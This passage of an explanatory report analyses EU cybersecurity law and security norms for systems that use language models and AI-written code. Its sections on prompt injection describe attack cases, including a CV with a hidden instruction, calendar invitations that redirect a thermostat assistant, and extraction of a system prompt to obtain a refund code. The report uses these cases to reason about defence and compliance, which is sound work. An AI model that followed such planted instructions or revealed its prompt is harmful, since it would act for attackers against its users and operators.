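A company can also count as the manufacturer of a product it did not develop. This happens to importers and distributors that sell a product under their own name, and to anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it. Suppose a reseller has an agent rewrite a camera's login system before selling the camera. If the rewrite is a substantial modification, the reseller takes on the manufacturer's duties.

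Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must also exercise due diligence when they use other people's components, including free open-source packages, even if an agent chose them. The Act does not apply to people who only contribute code to open-source projects they are not responsible for, so a manufacturer can't shift its duties to them. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has developed.

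Ludvigsen argues that using language models creates many risks that conflict with legal obligations in security regulation. The argument is more convincing for a model that runs inside a product than for one that writes the product's code. The act regulates the product's properties and the manufacturer's processes, so a manufacturer can comply if it properly checks and maintains generated code.

### NIS2 and the AI Act

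NIS2 is an EU directive that regulates organisations instead of products. Article 21 requires organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing to take appropriate and proportionate security measures, including backups, access control, incident handling and secure development. It has no separate rules for AI, but organisations must also consider how securely their suppliers develop software, so a hospital could reasonably ask a supplier how it reviews generated code.

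Article 15 of the AI Act requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity only of high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as in recruitment, or because it is part of a regulated product. In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these rules, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, confirms the new timetable in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

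| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | In force and applicable | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | In force, not yet applicable | 11 December 2027 |
| NIS2, Article 21 | In force through national laws | October 2024, the deadline for national laws |
| AI Act, Article 15, high-risk uses | Postponed from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
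| AI Act, Article 15, regulated products | Postponed from 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI in a regulated product is high-risk. AI now qualifies only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI that only assists users or improves efficiency doesn't count. Machinery now follows its own sector's rules, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. A coding agent that writes ordinary software is generally not high-risk, so Article 15 does little to regulate generated code.

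### "Appropriate", "state of the art" and "no known exploitable vulnerabilities"

The general rule in Annex I, which Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025) reproduces, is that each product must have an "appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". This leaves room for judgement, but the manufacturer has to document its risk assessment and can't simply assert that the risk is low.

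*State of the art* depends on the best techniques available, so an unchanged product can fall behind. The Cyber Resilience Act applies the phrase to encryption, and organisations under NIS2 must consider both the state of the art and the cost. In Anthropic's July comparison, attackers succeeded ten times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Claude Opus 5. An organisation that chose the more vulnerable model to read strangers' emails would struggle to argue that its resistance to injection was state of the art. It could still argue that the choice was appropriate if the model had no access to anything valuable.

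*No known exploitable vulnerabilities* is closer to a yes-or-no condition, which applies when the manufacturer puts the product on the market. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical conditions. The act doesn't define "known". If nobody tests whether the shop's app displays other customers' invoices, the missing ownership check might not count as known. But not knowing would be a weak defence, because leaving out such an obvious check would hardly be appropriate, and manufacturers have a separate duty to test their products.

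Prompt injection, by contrast, is a known problem. Suppose an attacker sends malicious calendar invitations to 50,000 owners of a thermostat whose assistant reads their calendars. If 0.2% of the attempts succeed, as in the tests of Opus 5, about 100 thermostats will follow the attacker's instructions. On a strict reading, a manufacturer could never sell a product whose model reads text from strangers.

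It makes more sense to judge the product as a whole. If ordinary code keeps the temperature between 5 and 30 degrees and stops the assistant from sending data out, the attacker gains little, and the manufacturer can argue that the vulnerability isn't exploitable in practice. That argument fails if the assistant can also unlock the front door.

### Attacks without a complete defence

Article 15(5) of the AI Act lists several kinds of attack specific to AI, including tampering with training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The list doesn't name prompt injection, but the second category seems to cover it. Providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these attacks. The law doesn't seem to require perfect prevention, which would make the other measures largely unnecessary.

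The recruiting system in David C's example, where a candidate hides an instruction in a CV, would be high-risk. To comply with Article 15(5), its provider could remove invisible text, choose a resistant model and measure how often planted instructions change a score. It could flag suspicious CVs and keep all of them so it can rescore them if someone discovers a new attack. It could also limit the model to suggesting scores and let a recruiter decide whom to interview. If the remaining risk were too high, the provider might have to stop using a language model for this task.

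How much risk is acceptable remains unclear, partly because the standards are late. One indication comes from the omnibus, in which the European Union banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The EU considers safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, even when users try to get around them. This suggests that EU lawmakers accept a demonstrated reduction in risk where no perfect safeguard exists, although it is not an interpretation of Article 15.

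### A small company's thermostat

Suppose a company with 20 employees starts selling a connected thermostat in January 2028. A coding agent wrote most of the firmware, and the company runs a server that lets owners control the thermostat from their phones. Since this is an ordinary thermostat with no security function, the company can assess its conformity without an outside body. It must be able to show:

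- a risk assessment that explains how the thermostat meets each requirement in Annex I, or why a requirement doesn't apply
- a software bill of materials, and evidence that the company checked the packages the agent chose
- the results of tests and reviews of both the firmware and the server
- how it dealt with known vulnerabilities before release
- secure default settings and a secure way to deliver updates
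- the length of the support period and the reasons for it
- a contact point and a procedure for people who report vulnerabilities
- technical documentation and a declaration of conformity, which it must keep for at least ten years

The company doesn't have to show which lines the agent wrote. It should probably still record which model it used, because manufacturers must account for changes in their development process, and a new coding model is arguably one. It must also be able to repair the firmware for years after the vendor retires the model that wrote it.

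Copied code could leave a gap in this evidence. If the agent reproduced a vulnerable function from an open-source library without installing the library, the bill of materials wouldn't list the library. A scanner that compares the list with known vulnerabilities would then miss the flaw, even though it is public. A security test of the firmware might find it.

Suppose attackers find the flaw first. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's guidance, a manufacturer counts as aware once it is reasonably certain, after an initial assessment, that someone is exploiting a vulnerability. If the company reaches that point at 10:00 on Friday 3 March 2028, it must send the early warning by 10:00 on Saturday and the notification by 10:00 on Monday. If it releases a fix on 10 March, it must send the final report by 24 March. It must also inform the affected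 owners.

Fines for breaking the act can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. In Monday's notification, the company has to describe, as far as it knows, the general nature of the vulnerability and what owners can do about it, which will be hard to work out over a weekend if nobody there has read the firmware.

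## Does using a language model break security norms by its nature?

Using a language model doesn't by its nature break most security norms, because most norms restrict what a system relies on, and engineers can often avoid relying on the model. The main exception is the norm of keeping data apart from commands, which no current model does internally. Ludvigsen concludes instead that systems using language models satisfy none of the norms.

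### The case against models

Ludvigsen lists five norms for all security work:

- Do not rely on secrecy for the core parts of a system.
- Follow best practice if possible.
- Ideally, follow the state of the art.
- Understand every component, action, possible weakness and role of the system.
- Keep the system available when people need it.

Other norms each apply to one stage of a system's life. During development, engineers should include security as early as possible and understand the system's dependencies. In deployment, a security failure should not cause a safety failure, and security measures should not interfere with other systems. When a system gets old, its owners should disconnect it from the network, publicly explain its remaining vulnerabilities, and replace it without leaving gaps for attackers.

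The case against using language models for security is that they infer likely answers from training data, so some answers will be wrong, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. Outsiders usually can't inspect the data or all of the model's structure. Security software may handle thousands of queries a second, so even a low error rate produces frequent mistakes. A rule-based system, which Ludvigsen calls symbolic AI, gives only the answers its programmed rules allow. A company that uses a language model for security therefore accepts a risk it could have avoided.

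These reasons support only part of the conclusion. They are relevant to secrecy, understanding and safe deployment. But a wrong answer doesn't make a system secret or unavailable, and a company can retire a system that contains a model as responsibly as any other. Ludvigsen's list also omits the separation of data from commands. Including it would have strengthened the case, because publishing a model or building it in-house doesn't separate the two.

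### Secrecy and closed models

Ludvigsen writes that a language model violates Kerckhoffs's principle unless a company makes it in-house and fully understands it. But the principle is about what designers may assume. Petitcolas, in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, states that they should treat everything except the keys as public knowledge. They don't have to publish anything, so a bank can keep its source code confidential and still comply, provided its accounts would stay safe if the code leaked.

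A closed model passes the same test if the system would stay secure after somebody published the model. The shop's billing assistant passes as long as the invoice function checks who owns each invoice, because a copy of the model would not get an attacker past that check. It would fail if the shop relied on the model to resist prompt injection, even if the shop had built the model itself. Attackers who have a copy of a model can search for text that misleads it much more efficiently than those who can only send it messages, so part of a closed model's resistance may depend on its secrecy.

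Relying on a hidden system prompt clearly breaks the principle. A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user's text. Suppose the shop's prompt includes an instruction to approve a refund for anyone who quotes a certain code. A customer who gets the assistant to reveal its instructions can use the code to claim refunds. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and to keep passwords out of it. Natanzi and Tang likewise describe prompts as "potentially recoverable configuration, not secure storage". They add that a leak does little harm if the prompt contains only general guidance.

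Kerckhoffs also wanted users to be able to change the key at will. The shop can replace a leaked password, but rewriting a leaked prompt achieves little, because an attacker can probably extract the new version in the same way.

### Understanding every component

The norm of understanding every component is a more serious problem for models. Ludvigsen connects this norm with auditing and investigations after a failure. An investigator can trace a wrong invoice to a line of ordinary code, but nobody can trace a model's wrong answer in the same way.

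Taken literally, though, the norm rules out nearly every modern system. Few programmers could explain everything their compiler does. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, processor flaws that let programs read memory they shouldn't have been able to read. Some of the affected designs dated from the 1990s. Organisations often don't know which components they have. The programming language PHP, for example, is often hidden inside other software. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* (2026) reports that when maintainers fixed two critical flaws in PHP, which is behind up to 70% of websites, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told organisations to find out where they were running it.

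Engineers accept components that they can't fully inspect because they have something else to rely on.

| Component | What engineers rely on | Is the same available for a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | A language standard that defines correct output | Rarely, because most requests have no single correct answer |
| Processor | A manual that specifies every instruction, and long use by many people | There are many users, but no such manual, and each new version may behave differently |
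| Employee | Limited access, supervision and personal accountability | Limited access and supervision, but not accountability |

The comparison therefore offers only a limited defense of using models. It does suggest a more realistic norm, that engineers have to know what a component can affect, what happens when it fails and how they would notice. The shop's engineers meet this norm if they can show that the worst the assistant can do is misstate a customer's own bill, but not if it has the password to the live database. Even when they meet it, they may never find out why the assistant gave a particular wrong answer.

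### When 99% is good enough

Ludvigsen considers an accuracy near 99% too low for security and rejects error rates above a couple of percent for systems that handle thousands of queries a second. This is right for a model whose output takes effect without being checked. Even 99.99% would often be too low, as the arithmetic of safety integrity levels shows.

The argument fails when someone verifies the output before using it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of possible vulnerabilities that its models found in open-source software. By 2 November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these findings and confirmed 6,009. The other 367, or 5.8%, were wrong. That is well above Ludvigsen's limit, but these errors only took up the reviewers' time.

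Generated code is a less clear case. People usually check it before it ships, but they miss some faults, which then run at full speed like any others. Anthropic's *Claude Security*, a page about the company's vulnerability scanner, promises that no patch the model writes will ship without the user's approval. How much protection that approval provides depends on how well the user reviews the patch.

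### Rule-based AI as the alternative

Ludvigsen suggests using rule-based AI to alert staff to problems and to monitor activity in a system. Its advantage is that engineers can predict and test its behaviour. But if whoever writes the rules forgets a case, the AI gets that case wrong every time. Many code scanners work by fixed rules, which is why they mostly fail to detect missing ownership checks. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* contrasts such scanning with the company's own product, in which the model traces how data moves between files.

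Rule-based AI also can't do much of what language models do. Ludvigsen acknowledges that automated systems for advising developers on code are uncommon, and that both kinds of AI have trouble with traceability. No rule-based system could write the invoice function from a plain request, so the realistic alternative is a human programmer. Rules are more useful for checking what a model proposes.

Some of Ludvigsen's evidence is also out of date. The claim that models can code only the simplest systems relies on 2022 and 2023 studies of GitHub Copilot. Current agents produce working code for most tasks in large existing projects. Ludvigsen also calls the use of language models in deployed security only theoretical, but vendors now use them to approve or block agents' actions. The low secure pass rates on realistic tasks still support the narrower claim that companies shouldn't ship generated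 code without checking it for security.

### The model as a part to contain

The rival view is that security norms apply to systems and the people who build them, so a model is one more part that engineers have to contain. Natanzi and Tang take this approach when they explain vulnerabilities as failures of information flow, provenance, privilege and state across the whole system. They point out that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database, even if both use the same model.

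Security engineers have long treated ordinary programs this way. They design operating systems to restrict programs because any program may be faulty or malicious, and nobody concludes from this that programs violate security norms by nature. Ludvigsen partly agrees, and recommends secondary systems around language models. In a footnote, Ludvigsen allows that a small, heavily supervised model might be acceptable, but adds that by then "it may be cheaper to not use them at all".

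As that remark shows, the main weakness of containment is that it can remove the reason for using the model. The ownership check barely limits the shop's assistant, because the assistant never needs a stranger's invoice. But suppose the shop also wants the assistant to read complaints and decide who deserves a refund. Ordinary code can't check whether a decision is right, because that requires reading the complaint, which is why the shop wanted a model. If an employee has to reread every complaint, the assistant saves little work.

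The shop could instead limit the damage by capping refunds at €50 a year for each customer. With 2,000 customers, wrong refunds would cost at most €100,000 a year, and the shop can decide whether it could afford that. Such a cap is impossible when a single wrong answer could be catastrophic. Stricter containment can also reduce usefulness too much. FIDES, for example, stopped every attack but completed far fewer banking tasks than an ordinary agent. Whether a system with a model can comply therefore depends on the task and on how much usefulness its owner will give up.

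### Models that find and fix flaws

Models can also help engineers meet the norms. Techzine reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found with Claude Mythos Preview, and that companies used Claude Security to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic's published records include flaws in OpenSSL, the Linux kernel and the database PostgreSQL, all projects that experts have examined for years.

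If attackers can use a language model to find flaws in code, a company that never uses one to examine its own code may eventually fall short of Ludvigsen's norm of following the state of the art.

Models could also translate old programs into languages such as Rust, which prevent most of the memory errors that programmers make in C. About two thirds of the CVE records that Anthropic has published from its search are memory errors, so translation could remove a large share of flaws at once. Engineers can test a translation by giving the old and new programs the same inputs and comparing the results.

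Translation doesn't remove every flaw, however. Anthropic's records include a memory error in Firecracker, which is written mostly in Rust, a language that lets programmers bypass its checks where necessary. They also include a missing permission check in Gitea, a code-hosting program written in Go, which also protects memory. A faithful translation of the shop's invoice function would still lack the ownership check.

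Machine-checked proofs offer a stronger guarantee. In 2009, Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4, a small operating system kernel, does what its specification requires. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 20 person-years. Few companies could put that much work into a proof, but a model can do a good deal of it. A separate program with fixed rules checks every step and rejects a faulty proof, whether a person or a model wrote it. The unpredictability that Ludvigsen objects to therefore does no harm here, because a model's failed attempts only waste time. Somebody still has to specify the right property, since a proof that the invoice function returns the requested invoice would not show that the invoice belongs to the customer who requested it.

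### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

A flaw that somebody has found but nobody has fixed still endangers users. These were the totals for Anthropic's open-source programme on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 629 |
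| Marked as fixed in the public ledger | 217 |

In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck, a security company that sells vulnerability data, compares the 217 ledger entries marked as fixed with 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are a subset of the 629 patched flaws. Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, or about 4% counting only the ledger's "fixed" entries.

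Part of the gap is due to timing. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic added 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries after 8 September, so maintainers had less than two months to deal with them. But only 15 more entries were fixed in that period, which suggests that work on the older ones had also slowed.

VulnCheck also counts about 1,650 duplicates and treats them as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. This seems to be a misreading, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings.

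Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws. It has sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for all of them, which leaves maintainers to verify the findings themselves. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports. VulnCheck reports that 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low severity and nine were still undecided. Inflated severity ratings also make it harder for maintainers to decide which findings to address first. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

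The volume of reports has already changed one norm. Researchers normally report a flaw privately so that maintainers can fix it before attackers learn of it. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

Better checking before a report goes out seems to help. Cornelißen runs a small search of the same kind, which verifies each finding and sends maintainers evidence they can reproduce. By Cornelißen's own account, it has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80% of the flaws now have fixes. Paid staff also help. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, a pace that volunteers could hardly match.

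### The cost of patching in a hurry

Once a fix is published, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong and attack systems that haven't installed it. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* (2026) reports that a researcher using GPT-5.6 Sol found one of two critical flaws in PHP, and that the security company Wiz independently found both. Maintainers and companies prepared for two months before releasing the fixes on 21 October. According to ITPro, the network company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and later millions. On 26 October, CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the fixes.

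Organisations that patch this fast have little time for the testing that the norms require on a copy of their systems. Those that can't patch in time may have to give up availability instead. CISA advised them to disconnect their PHP systems, and The Indian Express' *PHP security alert* (2026) reports that some took their websites offline while they prepared.

In November, Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to this work, saying some systems had not come back up after PHP patching. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), the agency mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance. Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration also had outages that week, but TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years*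 (2026) gives a different cause for each. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix and said AI was not the cause. On this evidence, only the NSA outage is linked to flaws found with a model.

If models keep finding flaws at this rate, organisations will need to make emergency updates routine. With an accurate inventory, they could see at once which machines run PHP. A tested way to undo a failed update, which NIST's draft development framework already recommends, would let them patch quickly without risking a long outage.
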